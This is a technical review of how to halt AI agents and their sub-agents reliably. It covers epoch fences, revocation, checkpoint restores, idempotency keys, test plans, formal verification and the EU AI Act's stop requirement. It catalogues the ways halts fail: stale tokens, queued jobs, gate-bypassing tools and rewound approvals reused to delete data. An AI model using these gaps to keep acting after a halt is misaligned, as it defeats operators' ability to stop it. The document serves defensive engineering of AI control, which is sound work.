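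The system can't detect harm in a single permitted action. In another benchmark, 60.4 percent of attacks that aimed to do direct damage still got through. The system also keeps a separate history for each session, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in another.

Muruaga's permissions can expire, but he doesn't describe a procedure for revoking them. In a halt, their main benefit is to reduce the damage a sub-agent can do before the last fence is in place. The limits also have to work for sub-agents running in parallel. If a parent with 100 operations left gives ten sub-agents a limit of 100 each, no limit exceeds the parent's, but together they can perform 1,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, therefore requires that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent has left. It also forbids a delegated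 permission from outlasting the one it came from, so a sub-agent can't keep using a halted agent's permission after the original would have expired.

### Delegated work in the worked case

Suppose the company uses Zhu and Wang's protocol for the release agent. The operator halts the agent at 14:00:00, the issuer retires epoch 7, and every listed service has installed its fence by 14:00:02. The deployment service checks the epoch at its commit point. The table shows what happens to the outstanding work.

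| Outstanding work | What the services report | Effects after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Calls by the ten sub-agents | Receipts for the calls accepted before the fences, and refusals after that | About 20 |
| Deployment due at 14:00:05 | The service can no longer commit it | 0 |
| Thirty queued messages | The queue has refused each of the thirty by number | 0 |
| Job scheduled for 15:00 | The scheduler has disabled it and found no other timer from the release agent | 0 |
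| Shared sub-agent's session | A receipt for rebinding it to the other team's approval | None under the release agent's permission |

If all the reports are in by 14:00:04, the operator can get the verdict "quiescent" then, without waiting until 15:00 to see whether the job runs. About 20 effects followed the halt, each with a receipt. They include two calls that the shared sub-agent made for the release agent.

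A single item of work with no recorded outcome is enough to make the verdict "not quiescent". For example, the queue's records may show that it passed message 17 to the mail server just before the halt, while the mail server has no record of accepting or refusing it. The operator then knows to look for message 17.

An ordinary cascade would have stopped all ten sub-agents and interrupted the other team. If two of the ten ran on a supplier's computers and the cascade followed only the company's own records, those two could have made another 5,400 calls before their tokens expired at 14:45. VERA would have identified the nine sub-agents that lost their only approval, including any at the supplier. It would not have dealt with the thirty messages or the scheduled job, because they aren't agents in its graph.

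If an outside company runs the scheduler and carries out the job on its own servers, without offering a query, a fence, an expiry or a receipt, the verdict is "indeterminate" at 14:00:04. It remains so at 15:01, even if nobody has noticed the job running, because the job may have run without a visible result, or the scheduler may start it late, at 15:10.

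## Restarting after a halt

After a halt, a company usually wants to restart the agent or a corrected version of it. Most frameworks can restart an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, so it doesn't repeat hours of work. But a checkpoint from before the halt contains no record of the halt. Restoring it can bring back an old credential, the retired epoch number, or a plan whose steps have already taken effect.

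### What a checkpoint brings back

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records, such as the conversation and the pending steps. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, save project files. E2B, which provides isolated machines for agents, can save a machine's files and memory, including running programs. None of these systems restores the outside world, so an agent restored from an earlier save has to deal with a bank account or a website as it is now.

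E2B's broad snapshots keep the different parts of the agent's state consistent with each other. They are also the riskiest to restore after a halt, because they bring back any tokens and timers in the machine's memory, and a customer can start several machines from one snapshot. E2B keeps snapshots until somebody deletes them, and LangGraph sets no default limit on how many checkpoints it keeps, so an operator can't be sure of having found every old copy. Fences are more dependable because a copy restored next month will still carry epoch 7.

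Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and does so. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. In a simulation, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that recorded used approvals refused every reuse. Two attempts are too few to establish a rate, but the example shows why the service has to keep the record of use.

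A restored agent can also be wrong about its own work. Cline lets users restore the project files without restoring the conversation, so the agent may have a record of passing tests for code that is no longer there.

### A safe order of work

The agent should stay stopped until the last of these steps:

1. Settle every effect whose outcome is unknown, using the records of the service that would have made it final.
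2. Issue fresh grants and credentials under the new epoch, and load none from the checkpoint.
3. Go through the work left over from before the halt, and either discard each item or get a new approval for it.
4. Resume the agent, once.

Resolving unknown outcomes comes first because nobody can sensibly approve leftover work without knowing what has already happened. Issuing fresh grants comes next because any reapproved work needs a grant the sinks will accept.

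#### Settling unknown outcomes

The checkpoint can't show whether an effect happened just before the agent stopped. If the agent makes a payment and then saves its progress, a failure in between leaves a payment with no record, and the restored agent pays again. If it saves its progress first, the same failure leaves a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped effect in 90 workflows, and saving first did so in 93. Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem, though these figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately caused the failure between the two operations.

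The operator therefore needs the services' records, such as the receipts that sinks produce during a halt. If a service's records don't show whether a step took effect, that step should stay out of the restarted plan until somebody has resolved the question with the supplier.

#### Fresh grants and new approvals

Some platforms replace credentials automatically. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when it restarts an environment. The operator also has to lift the "halted" setting at the issuer, and the agent must not be able to lift it itself.

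Relabeling all the leftover work with the new epoch number would make the fences accept the work they were meant to stop. Each item needs a decision, and the framework has to follow it. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a study of how agent frameworks restart, reports that LangGraph failed to do so. Khan answered "yes" to a paused approval request, returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. The same thing happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. LlamaIndex Workflows followed the new answer in a similar test. After a halt, creating a new approval request is safer than answering an old one again.

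#### Resuming once

An operator and an automatic recovery program might both try to restart the agent. Khan had up to 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 effects in all ten trials on each of two databases.

The processes don't have to start at exactly the same time, because LangGraph doesn't reliably mark the approval as used until the approved step has finished. When that step took two seconds, four processes starting up to a second apart all used the same approval. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in the shared database before doing anything else. Only one process then succeeded, and the others received an error.

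### Effects that happen twice

Fences don't prevent a restarted agent from repeating an action, because its new requests carry the new epoch. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a retry. The agent's software creates a key for an action, saves it, and sends it with the request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result instead of acting again.

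The software has to save the key before sending the request, in a place that restoring a checkpoint won't overwrite. The service also has to keep the key until the software retries. If a service deletes keys after a day and the halt lasts a weekend, the service will treat a retry on Monday as a new request.

Retrying a request is the wrong way to find out whether it went through. If the first request never arrived, the retry will carry out the action, which may be the one the operator wanted to stop. A read-only query of the service's records doesn't have this risk.

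Frameworks differ in whether they retain completed work. In his tests of stop controls, Khan found that LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK retained it when a run resumed after an approval. LangGraph repeated whatever the paused step had done before it asked for approval. His later study covers more ways of restarting, with these results:

| Framework | How the run restarted | Completed work |
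|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | After an approval pause | Earlier steps retained |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | After a crash | Repeated |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | From a checkpoint, after an error | Repeated |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | After an approval between two steps | Retained |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | After a wait in the middle of a step | Start of the step repeated |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | From saved state | Retained |
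| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | After a crash in the middle of a step | Run couldn't resume |

The two LangGraph findings about approvals are compatible, because LangGraph reruns the paused step from its beginning but doesn't rerun earlier ones. After a crash, however, it can repeat finished work. Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a task's result, then resumed in a new process, and the task ran again. LangGraph's documentation says that successful steps don't run again in this situation.

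LlamaIndex warns developers that the start of a step may repeat, so they can plan for it. CrewAI's documentation says completed work will not run again after a restart, but Khan found that it did. CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values, so its final total was the same as if the work had run once. Only Khan's separate log of effects showed the repeat. If that work had charged a customer's card, an operator checking CrewAI's state would not have seen the second charge.

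Durable-execution engines handle this better. One of them, DBOS, kept completed work after Khan killed its process, as Temporal had in his earlier tests. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to resume after an approval, but the delay matters little if a person takes minutes to decide.

### When the model writes a different request

An idempotency key, like the keys for the gate described earlier, has to stay the same on a retry. An ordinary program can resend a saved request, but a restored agent may instead call the model again to choose the next step, and the model then generates a new request.

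Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed answer, which crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and sends another $500. Bob has now received $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

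Zheng and colleagues tested this using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected duplicate payments by reference number. The bank paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. This was a small test of one model, and the result was almost inevitable because two random reference numbers hardly ever match. The simplest remedy is to have ordinary software, instead of the model, create the reference number from something stable, such as the invoice number.

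A stable key doesn't help if the restored agent chooses a different plan. It might split the payment into two transfers of $250, which wouldn't match the original request. Turning down the model's randomness doesn't guarantee the same plan either, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. Wu and colleagues restored agents to a checkpoint and ran the later work again up to three times. In 67.7 percent of 1,735 executions, a rerun produced a different result that could affect the task. They defined such differences broadly, and many were probably harmless, but a restored agent can't be relied on to repeat its earlier actions.

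ACRFence, the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, is a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the record:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result and doesn't repeat the action.
- If the purpose has changed, for example because the recipient is different, ACRFence blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
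- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it makes the call.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would be wrong. They acknowledge that it could misjudge calls and that attackers might fool it. Some cases are also ambiguous. For example, two payments of $500 to the same person may both be genuine. For payments and deployments after a halt, it would probably be safer for a person to compare the agent's new plan with the list of effects that have already happened.

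### Effects that have already happened

A company can sometimes take a new action to compensate for an effect that has already committed, but some consequences usually remain.

| Effect | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse |
| Deployment | Restore the old version | Damage to users' data in the meantime |
| New cloud credential | Revoke it | Anything somebody has already done with it |
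| E-mail | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup | Changes since the backup, or the whole loss if there is none |

Compensation, like any other repair, needs its own permission. It also needs its own idempotency key, because a restart can repeat a refund as easily as a payment. The company can only compensate for effects it knows about. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new cloud credential and fails before recording it. After the restore, the agent requests another and manages only that one. The first credential remains active, and nobody knows to revoke it. This risk is another reason to settle unknown outcomes before restarting.

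Revoking an agent's permission may not end the company's legal responsibility for what the agent does next, and it generally doesn't cancel commitments the agent validly made beforehand. For later acts, Blycha and colleagues distinguish actual authority, which revocation ends, from ostensible authority, which the company has led others to believe the agent has. Under common law, the company can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. They cite section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law, and *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader who hadn't been told. Both sources were written with human agents in mind, so courts may have to decide how far the rule applies to software. Blycha and colleagues propose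 sending revocations automatically to the other parties' systems, with contracts that treat this as notice. For people outside those contracts, they say, the effect would depend on legislation. A company that halts an agent should therefore promptly tell its suppliers and customers.

### Restarting in the worked case

Suppose the new version went live at 14:00:05 and three customer messages went out before the mail server installed its fence. The fences stopped the other 27 messages and the scheduled job. At 14:30, somebody restores the release agent from a checkpoint saved at 13:58, before the agent requested the deployment, queued the messages or scheduled the job.

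The checkpoint contains the sub-agents' old tokens, which don't expire until 14:45. Services with fences would refuse any calls made with these tokens, but services that check only the expiry time would accept another 9,000 calls from the ten sub-agents by then.

If the operator instead issues fresh grants under epoch 8, the fences accept the agent's requests, and the agent starts its old plan again. The table leaves out the sub-agents' calls.

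| How the company restarts the agent | Effects after the restart | Of these, duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh grants only | 32 | 4 |
| Fresh grants and stable idempotency keys | 28 | 0 |
| The same, after discarding the leftover work and removing it from the plan | 0 | 0 |

If the agent restarts with only fresh grants, it publishes the version again and sends all thirty messages, so three customers get the message twice. Stable keys, such as "release 5.2, customer 17", prevent the duplicates even if the model words the messages differently, but the other 27 messages and the job still go ahead. That is fine if the halt was a false alarm. If the operator halted the agent because it was publishing the wrong version, they should instead discard the leftover work, get separate approval to restore the old version, and send a correction to the three customers who already got the message.

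## What to test before relying on a halt

A company can find out whether its halt works by trying it before an emergency. Few of the failures described so far will occur in a trial where every service is running and every message arrives, so the company also has to cause them on purpose. It can do this in a copy of its system, with harmless test effects such as records in a table nobody reads. The test effects have to go through the same checks as real ones.

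### What to measure

Each sink needs a log that the agent can't change. The log should show every effect the sink accepted, the epoch each one carried, and the point at which the fence took effect. A team can then use the log to calculate four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Effects accepted after the fence | Count the effects under the retired epoch that come after the fence in the sink's log | 0 |
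| Time to quiescence | Time from the halt until every sink has its fence and all earlier work has a recorded outcome | A limit the company sets in advance |
| False reports of success | Count the runs where the system reports a complete halt but old work can still take effect | 0 |
| Valid work wrongly stopped | Divide the refused requests under other approvals by all such requests | As close to 0 as possible |

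The team should use the order of entries in the sink's own log to determine whether an effect came after the fence. They should also count effects between the halt and the fence. These aren't breaches, but they show how much an agent can do before the halt reaches the sink.

The longest time to quiescence is more informative than the average. Some runs may never reach quiescence, perhaps because a service doesn't recover. The team should report these runs separately, because leaving them out would make the average look better whenever a halt failed completely.

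A false report of success can take a long time to detect. In the worked case, a test that ended at 14:10 would miss the job scheduled for 15:00. The team has to keep watching until the last timer would have fired and the last token would have expired, or use shorter timers and token lifetimes in the test.

Each test needs some valid work running at the same time, such as the other team's tasks on the shared sub-agent, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly if the test counted only effects after the fence. The team should also count "indeterminate" verdicts, because a program that always returned that verdict would never make a false report but wouldn't help the operator.

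Zhu and Wang judged their tests by similar criteria. They required no false certificates, no effect under the old permission after a certificate was issued, and no loss of independently approved work. They set no target for speed, so a company has to choose its own.

### A test plan

| Test | Fault to cause | Expected result | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt just before commit | Hold a deployment just before its commit point, install the fence, then release it | The sink refuses the deployment | Effects after the fence |
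| Halt just after commit | Let a deployment commit, then install the fence | The deployment stands, and the sink has a receipt for it | Committed effects without a receipt |
| Blocked tool | Make a tool wait on a worker thread and halt the agent meanwhile | The tool may keep running, but the sink refuses its request | Effects after the fence |
| Lost revocation | Discard the notice to one service | The service refuses the credential once it expires, and nobody sees a report of success before then | Calls after the halt, false reports |
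| Late revocation | Delay the notice by a minute | The service refuses the credential from the moment the notice arrives | Calls during the delay |
| Partition | Cut a sink off from the issuer, halt the agent, and reconnect the sink ten minutes later | The system reports success only after the sink confirms its fence | False reports, time to quiescence |
| Clock error | Set a service's clock 30 seconds slow, then 30 seconds fast | The slow clock extends access by at most 30 seconds, and the fast one doesn't extend it | Time of the last accepted call, valid requests refused |
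| Crash during the halt | Kill the issuer after it saves the new epoch but before it installs any fence | The issuer restarts, finishes installing the fences, and grants nothing under the old epoch | Time to quiescence, grants after the halt |
| Stale process | Pause a process before the halt and resume it afterwards | The process can't use or extend the old permission | Effects after the fence |
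| Restored backup | Restore the issuer, and in another run a sink, from a backup made before the halt | The old epoch stays retired and the fences stay in place | Epoch after recovery, effects after the fence |
| Queued job | Queue a message and schedule a job, both due after the halt | The sink refuses both but accepts another program's message | Effects after the fence, valid work wrongly stopped |
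| Unlisted path | Give the agent a tool that bypasses the gate and isn't on the list of services | The network or the sink refuses the tool's request | Effects at the sink with no record at the gate |

Tests around the commit point need exact timing. If a commit takes five milliseconds and the team halts the agent at a random moment in a ten-second task, the halt will happen during the commit in only about one run in 2,000. Adding a hook to the test version of the service, a point where the service waits for the test program, is more efficient because the team can then choose the order of events in every run. The team usually can't add a hook to another company's service, so it has to test that service with many runs, halting the agent at random times.

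A company that uses a gate should test the blocked tool at two points. In the first test, the tool waits before requesting permission from the gate, and the gate should refuse the request after the halt. In the second, the tool waits after the gate has released its action. The gate can't recall the action at that point, so the effect will happen unless the sink also checks.

Overlapping mechanisms can hide a broken one. If the operator revokes the sub-agents' tokens while the sinks install fences, the team can't tell from a refused call whether the fence works. The team should therefore test fences with the tokens still valid, and test revocation without fences. It can test them together afterwards.

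To test crash recovery, Khan killed his gate during a run and restarted it from its saved log. The gate still refused work from cancelled runs and repeats of completed actions, and it accepted new work. If a crash cuts off the log's last entry, the gate skips it, which is safe because the gate had not yet confirmed that entry. If an earlier entry is unreadable, the gate refuses to start because some of its fences might be missing. When Khan tried a tool with no gate running, the wrapper refused the action.

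A team can test the stale-process case by adapting etcd's two small programs on pkg.go.dev, which reproduce a late request from a client whose lease has expired.

Unlisted paths are the hardest to test because the team can create only the ones it thinks of. A planted tool shows whether the network blocks one known bypass. To look for unknown ones, the team can compare the sink's log with the gate's. Any effect recorded only in the sink's log bypassed the gate. This comparison also works on live systems if the company can read the sink's log.

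### The quiescence paper's 17 cases

Zhu and Wang's suite includes a test of what stops a late effect. It uses the worker process described earlier, which acknowledges a cancellation and then presents its scheduled action to the sink anyway. The versions of the test differ only in the controller's other steps.

With cancellation alone, the sink accepted the late effect in both cases tested. When the controller also raised the epoch but installed no fence, the sink accepted the effect in the one case tested. With both a new epoch and a fence, the sink refused it in both cases tested. Since the action and its timing were the same, the fence explains the refusals.

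The full suite has 17 cases, and all of them had the result that Zhu and Wang had specified.

| What the case tests | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Late effect accepted |
| New epoch without a fence | 1 | Late effect accepted, verdict "not quiescent" |
| New epoch and fence | 2 | Late effect refused, verdict "quiescent" |
| A restart after the fence, or a process that started before the halt | 2 | Late effect refused, verdict "quiescent" |
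| Work that moves to another team's approval | 1 | Work continued, verdict "quiescent" |
| Effects accepted before the fence | 1 | Both effects had receipts, verdict "quiescent" |
| An open task, or a message in transit | 2 | Verdict "not quiescent" |
| A service that can't supply evidence, or a missing fence | 2 | Verdict "indeterminate" |
| Repeated, incomplete or invalid requests | 4 | Exact repeat returned the same certificate, the others failed |

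A program can pass its tests because the tests contain the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Zhu and Wang wrote a checker that shares no code with the protocol. It has its own list of expected outcomes and uses the recorded events to determine whether each decision was right. Its findings matched all 17 results.

The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways to see whether the checker would reject them. For example, some changes moved the sending of a message to after the halt, and others inserted details from a different case. Each record contains hashes that would normally reveal tampering, so the researchers recalculated them after every change. That way, the checker could find the error only by checking the events against the rules. It rejected all 44 altered versions.

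This is good evidence that the checker does more than confirm whatever it receives. But Zhu and Wang wrote both programs, so a misunderstanding of the problem could affect both. The checker is also limited to what the test program recorded.

Zhu and Wang didn't test any outside service. A label such as "MCP task" in their suite names a kind of work and doesn't mean they connected to an MCP server. The suite also leaves out some of the faults in the plan above. It tests a restart only after the fence is in place, so no case covers a crash between raising the epoch and installing fences. No case restores an old backup or changes a clock.

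### An independent test that found failures

Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) shows what outside testers can find in widely used software. Jepsen tests a database by causing faults while programs use it, then checks whether the results violate the database's guarantees. etcd is a data store that also provides locks, which are meant to let only one program at a time change something. Each lock depends on a lease.

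Jepsen ran etcd on groups of five machines. It cut network connections in several patterns, crashed and paused machines, added and removed others, and set clocks wrong by up to hundreds of seconds. Ordinary reads and writes passed every test, but two programs could hold the same lock at once. With leases of one to three seconds, this generally happened within a few minutes, even when the machines and network were healthy.

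To measure the damage, Jepsen had five processes use a lock to protect a set of numbers. Each process read the set, waited about a second, and wrote it back with one number added. If two processes held the lock at the same time, both could start from the same set, and the later write would erase the other's number. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, the set lost about 18 percent of the updates that etcd's users would have believed complete.

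This was partly due to a bug: if a process lost its lease while waiting for a lock, etcd would still give it the lock without checking the lease again. The developers fixed this, but Jepsen points out that no such fix can make the locks fully safe, because a paused process looks the same as a crashed one. Jepsen's remedy is a fencing token that the storage checks. Jepsen found no problem in its tests when the protected data was in etcd itself and each write checked the lock in the same transaction.

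The etcd team accepted the main point. In its response, the team explained that a lock gives a weaker guarantee for anything outside etcd, and called its own earlier example misleading. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for Jepsen's work and etcd's developers helped with it, so the work was not entirely independent of the industry. But the testers hadn't built the product, and they publicly reported a serious fault in it.

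The results concern one version of etcd from 2019, so the 18 percent figure is weak evidence about etcd today. They still show why a test of a halt has to check the sinks as well as the issuer. The damage was in the data that the lock was supposed to protect, so a team that had checked only etcd's stored data would have concluded that everything worked. The team should also run some tests without faults, since a few of the failures may occur without them.

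### How many runs are enough

A fault that depends on timing may appear in one run and not in the next. A Jepsen tutorial on cljdoc, a site for software documentation, has readers run the same test several times, and only some runs fail. In a failed run, one program reads the value 3 after another has changed it to 4.

A series of clean runs therefore sets a limit on the failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. Suppose each run fails independently with probability *p*. The probability that *n* runs in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest rate still compatible with *n* clean runs is the one that solves:

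(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a halt works in all *n* test runs and *n* is large, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1 percent. A halt that failed 1 percent of the time would still pass 300 runs in a row about 5 percent of the time. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 clean runs.

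| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Khan's gate released all 20 legitimate writes in his τ-bench test, but by the same calculation, that result is compatible with a gate that wrongly refuses up to 14 percent of legitimate writes.

At one minute each, 30,000 runs take about three weeks on one machine, or 17 hours on thirty. If one run fails, the team should find the cause and fix it, then restart the count, because the earlier runs tested different software.

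The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating the same sequence with the same timing 30,000 times gives little more information than running it once. It is better to vary the timing, the number of sub-agents and the order of messages. The limit still applies only to conditions like those tested, so 30,000 successful runs without a restored backup don't show what happens when one is restored.

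Some tests don't need this many repetitions. Zhu and Wang controlled the order of events, and the sink's decision involved no chance, so it would be strange to apply the formula to their two refusals and conclude that the failure rate could be 78 percent. Their result depends on whether the mechanism is correct, which formal methods are better suited to checking.

### What formal methods add

Formal methods check a model, which is a precise description of a program's possible states and the operations that change them. They can cover sequences of events that random tests might never produce. Khan used them on the part of his gate that decides whether to release an action. He wanted to show that the gate never releases a rejected action, an action from a cancelled run, or the same action twice, and that if an action needs approval, the gate holds it until somebody approves or rejects it.

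| Tool | What Khan checked with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, which verifies programs | The model, handling one operation at a time | 11 items verified, no errors |
| TLC, a model checker | Every order of operations for up to four runs with three actions each | 74.8 million states, no violations |
| TLAPS, a proof system | The model with any number of runs and actions | All 68 proof steps verified |
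| Loom, which tests programs with several threads | The gate's real code with two threads | Three tests, no failures |

TLC checks every state the model can reach, so it works only for small cases, and the largest case took about 29 minutes. The TLAPS proof uses induction, so it isn't limited to small cases. It shows that the rules hold when the gate starts and that no operation can break them, so they hold after any number of operations.

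This work found real mistakes. In one, a program could submit an action that was waiting for approval a second time, without the approval requirement, and the gate released it. The original request was still waiting, so a later approval released the action again. A random test exposed that error. Model checking found another, in which the gate recorded a late rejection of an action it had already released. Khan fixed both. (Another passage of his paper names two different defects, so the exact number is unclear.)

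#### From the model to the code

Verus, TLC and TLAPS checked the model, but the gate's code might still behave differently. So Khan gave the same random operations to the code and to a runnable copy of the model, and compared their decisions and stored data after each one. The two agreed on all 12 million operations.

Because the test found no disagreements, the rule of three limits the rate of disagreement to about 1 in 4 million operations. That limit is probably too low, because the operations came in 200,000 sequences and those within a sequence affect each other. Treating each sequence as one trial gives a limit of 1.5 disagreements per 100,000 sequences. Both limits apply only to the kinds of operations the test program generated. Khan also compared all 14,580 possible steps for two runs with two actions each, and again found no difference.

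He then deliberately put five errors into the code, one at a time. Comparing all the possible steps revealed four of them. Loom revealed the fifth, which matters only when a person's decision and a cancellation arrive at nearly the same time. As with Zhu and Wang's altered records, this shows only that the tests can detect the kinds of fault that somebody chose to try.

#### What remains unproved

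Khan says that comparing the model with the code is testing, not proof. He also has to trust the compiler, the programming language's standard library, the network software, the operating system, and the disk's confirmation that it saved the data. He argues that, for most of these, a fault would make the gate refuse an action instead of releasing it. To support this, he sent the gate 180,000 malformed messages, and none caused a release.

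The proofs also don't cover software outside the gate, so they don't show that every tool requests permission from the gate, that an approval comes from a responsible person, or that a tool does only what it requested permission to do.

The rules also don't guarantee that a waiting action ever gets a decision. An action that the gate never releases breaks none of them, so it could wait forever. Khan handles this with a separate program that rejects actions after a time limit. In his test, the limit was half a second, and the rejection held even when a valid approval arrived later.

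A company is unlikely to verify its whole system like this. Verifying only the small part that compares epochs and records fences makes more sense, because an error there would affect every halt. The company can test the connections to other services instead.

### Drills on live systems

A test copy can differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed, such as an outdated list of services or shorter cache times. A drill on the live system can reveal these differences and also tests the people involved.

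The safest first test uses a separate agent that has its own grants and acts only on harmless targets, such as the company's own e-mail address. If that works, the team can halt a real agent at a quiet time, with a restart plan ready. The team should use the test agent to try halts partway through a payment or deployment, rather than interrupt a real one.

A drill should time the halt from when someone decides the agent has to stop, not from when they press the button. If the person on duty needs two minutes to find the instructions and log in, ten sub-agents each making one call a second will complete 1,200 calls before the halt begins. Some drills should be unannounced and outside office hours, when the usual expert may be away.

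The number of calls after the halt can also show which mechanism stopped the agent. The figures from the earlier examples give a rough guide for the release agent's ten sub-agents.

| Calls after the halt | Likely reason they stopped |
|---|---|
| About 20 | The fences took effect within two seconds |
| Up to 400 | The sub-agents ran out of valid heartbeats |
| About 1,700 | A pushed revocation arrived after nearly three minutes |
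| Up to 3,000 | Services' cached answers expired after five minutes |
| 27,000 | The tokens expired at 14:45 |

A count of 400 would mean that the agent had stopped, but probably not because of the fences. The operator might regard that drill as a success even though the fences had failed and a backup mechanism had stopped the agent.

Twelve monthly drills without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent, so drills can't show that a halt is highly reliable. They are better at finding missing permissions, outdated instructions and services that nobody added to the list. A company should repeat them on a schedule and whenever an agent gets a new tool or a supplier changes its software.

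### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Some companies will also need test results for legal reasons. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under these rules, but one that only publishes software updates probably wouldn't.

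The supplier must provide the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it. The stop procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The supplier can build them into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the company using the system to put in place.

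The article gives no time limit and doesn't mention queued messages, sub-agents or credentials. Even so, a button that stops only the model probably isn't enough, because it is hard to see how a system could be in a safe state while its earlier requests were still changing people's records. The article doesn't prescribe any particular test, but a supplier with logs from the tests above could better defend its stop procedure.

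Some work may also have to continue after a halt to leave the system in a safe state. If an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database, a fence that refuses every further write could leave both databases unusable. The supplier should decide beforehand which steps have to be finished or undone, and give them a separate permission that stays valid after the halt.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review, the change entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

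- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that already come under EU safety rules.

### How good the evidence is

Most experiments on halting agents come from preprints published in 2026, and in many of them the same people designed both the mechanism and its tests. Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the 17 cases and the checker. Khan, who works independently, built the gate and chose the failures it had to prevent. Preprints may not have been peer reviewed, and authors naturally test for the problems they had in mind when they designed the system.

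The evidence that a halt can fail is stronger than the evidence that a gate prevents such failures. Khan shows that a cancelled tool can still produce an effect, and one repeatable example is enough to prove this. His test programs need no language model or paid account, so other researchers can check the result cheaply. It is harder to show that a gate blocks every late effect, because that also depends on faults nobody has tried.

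Many of the positive results come from simulated services or inert effects on one machine. They show that a mechanism can work as designed, but not that a bank, a mail provider and a scheduler run by three different companies will all install a fence in time. The findings about agent frameworks come from specific versions of real software, and later releases may behave differently.

Jepsen's analysis of etcd is the closest example of the outside testing that is still missing for halts. Outsiders chose the faults, tested a product that many companies use, and published results that its developers then accepted. Neither Khan nor Zhu and Wang report a comparable test of their systems. Until someone runs one, a company that adopts either design should treat the published results only as a reason to try it. People who didn't build the company's halt should choose the faults and write down the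 expected results before the first run.
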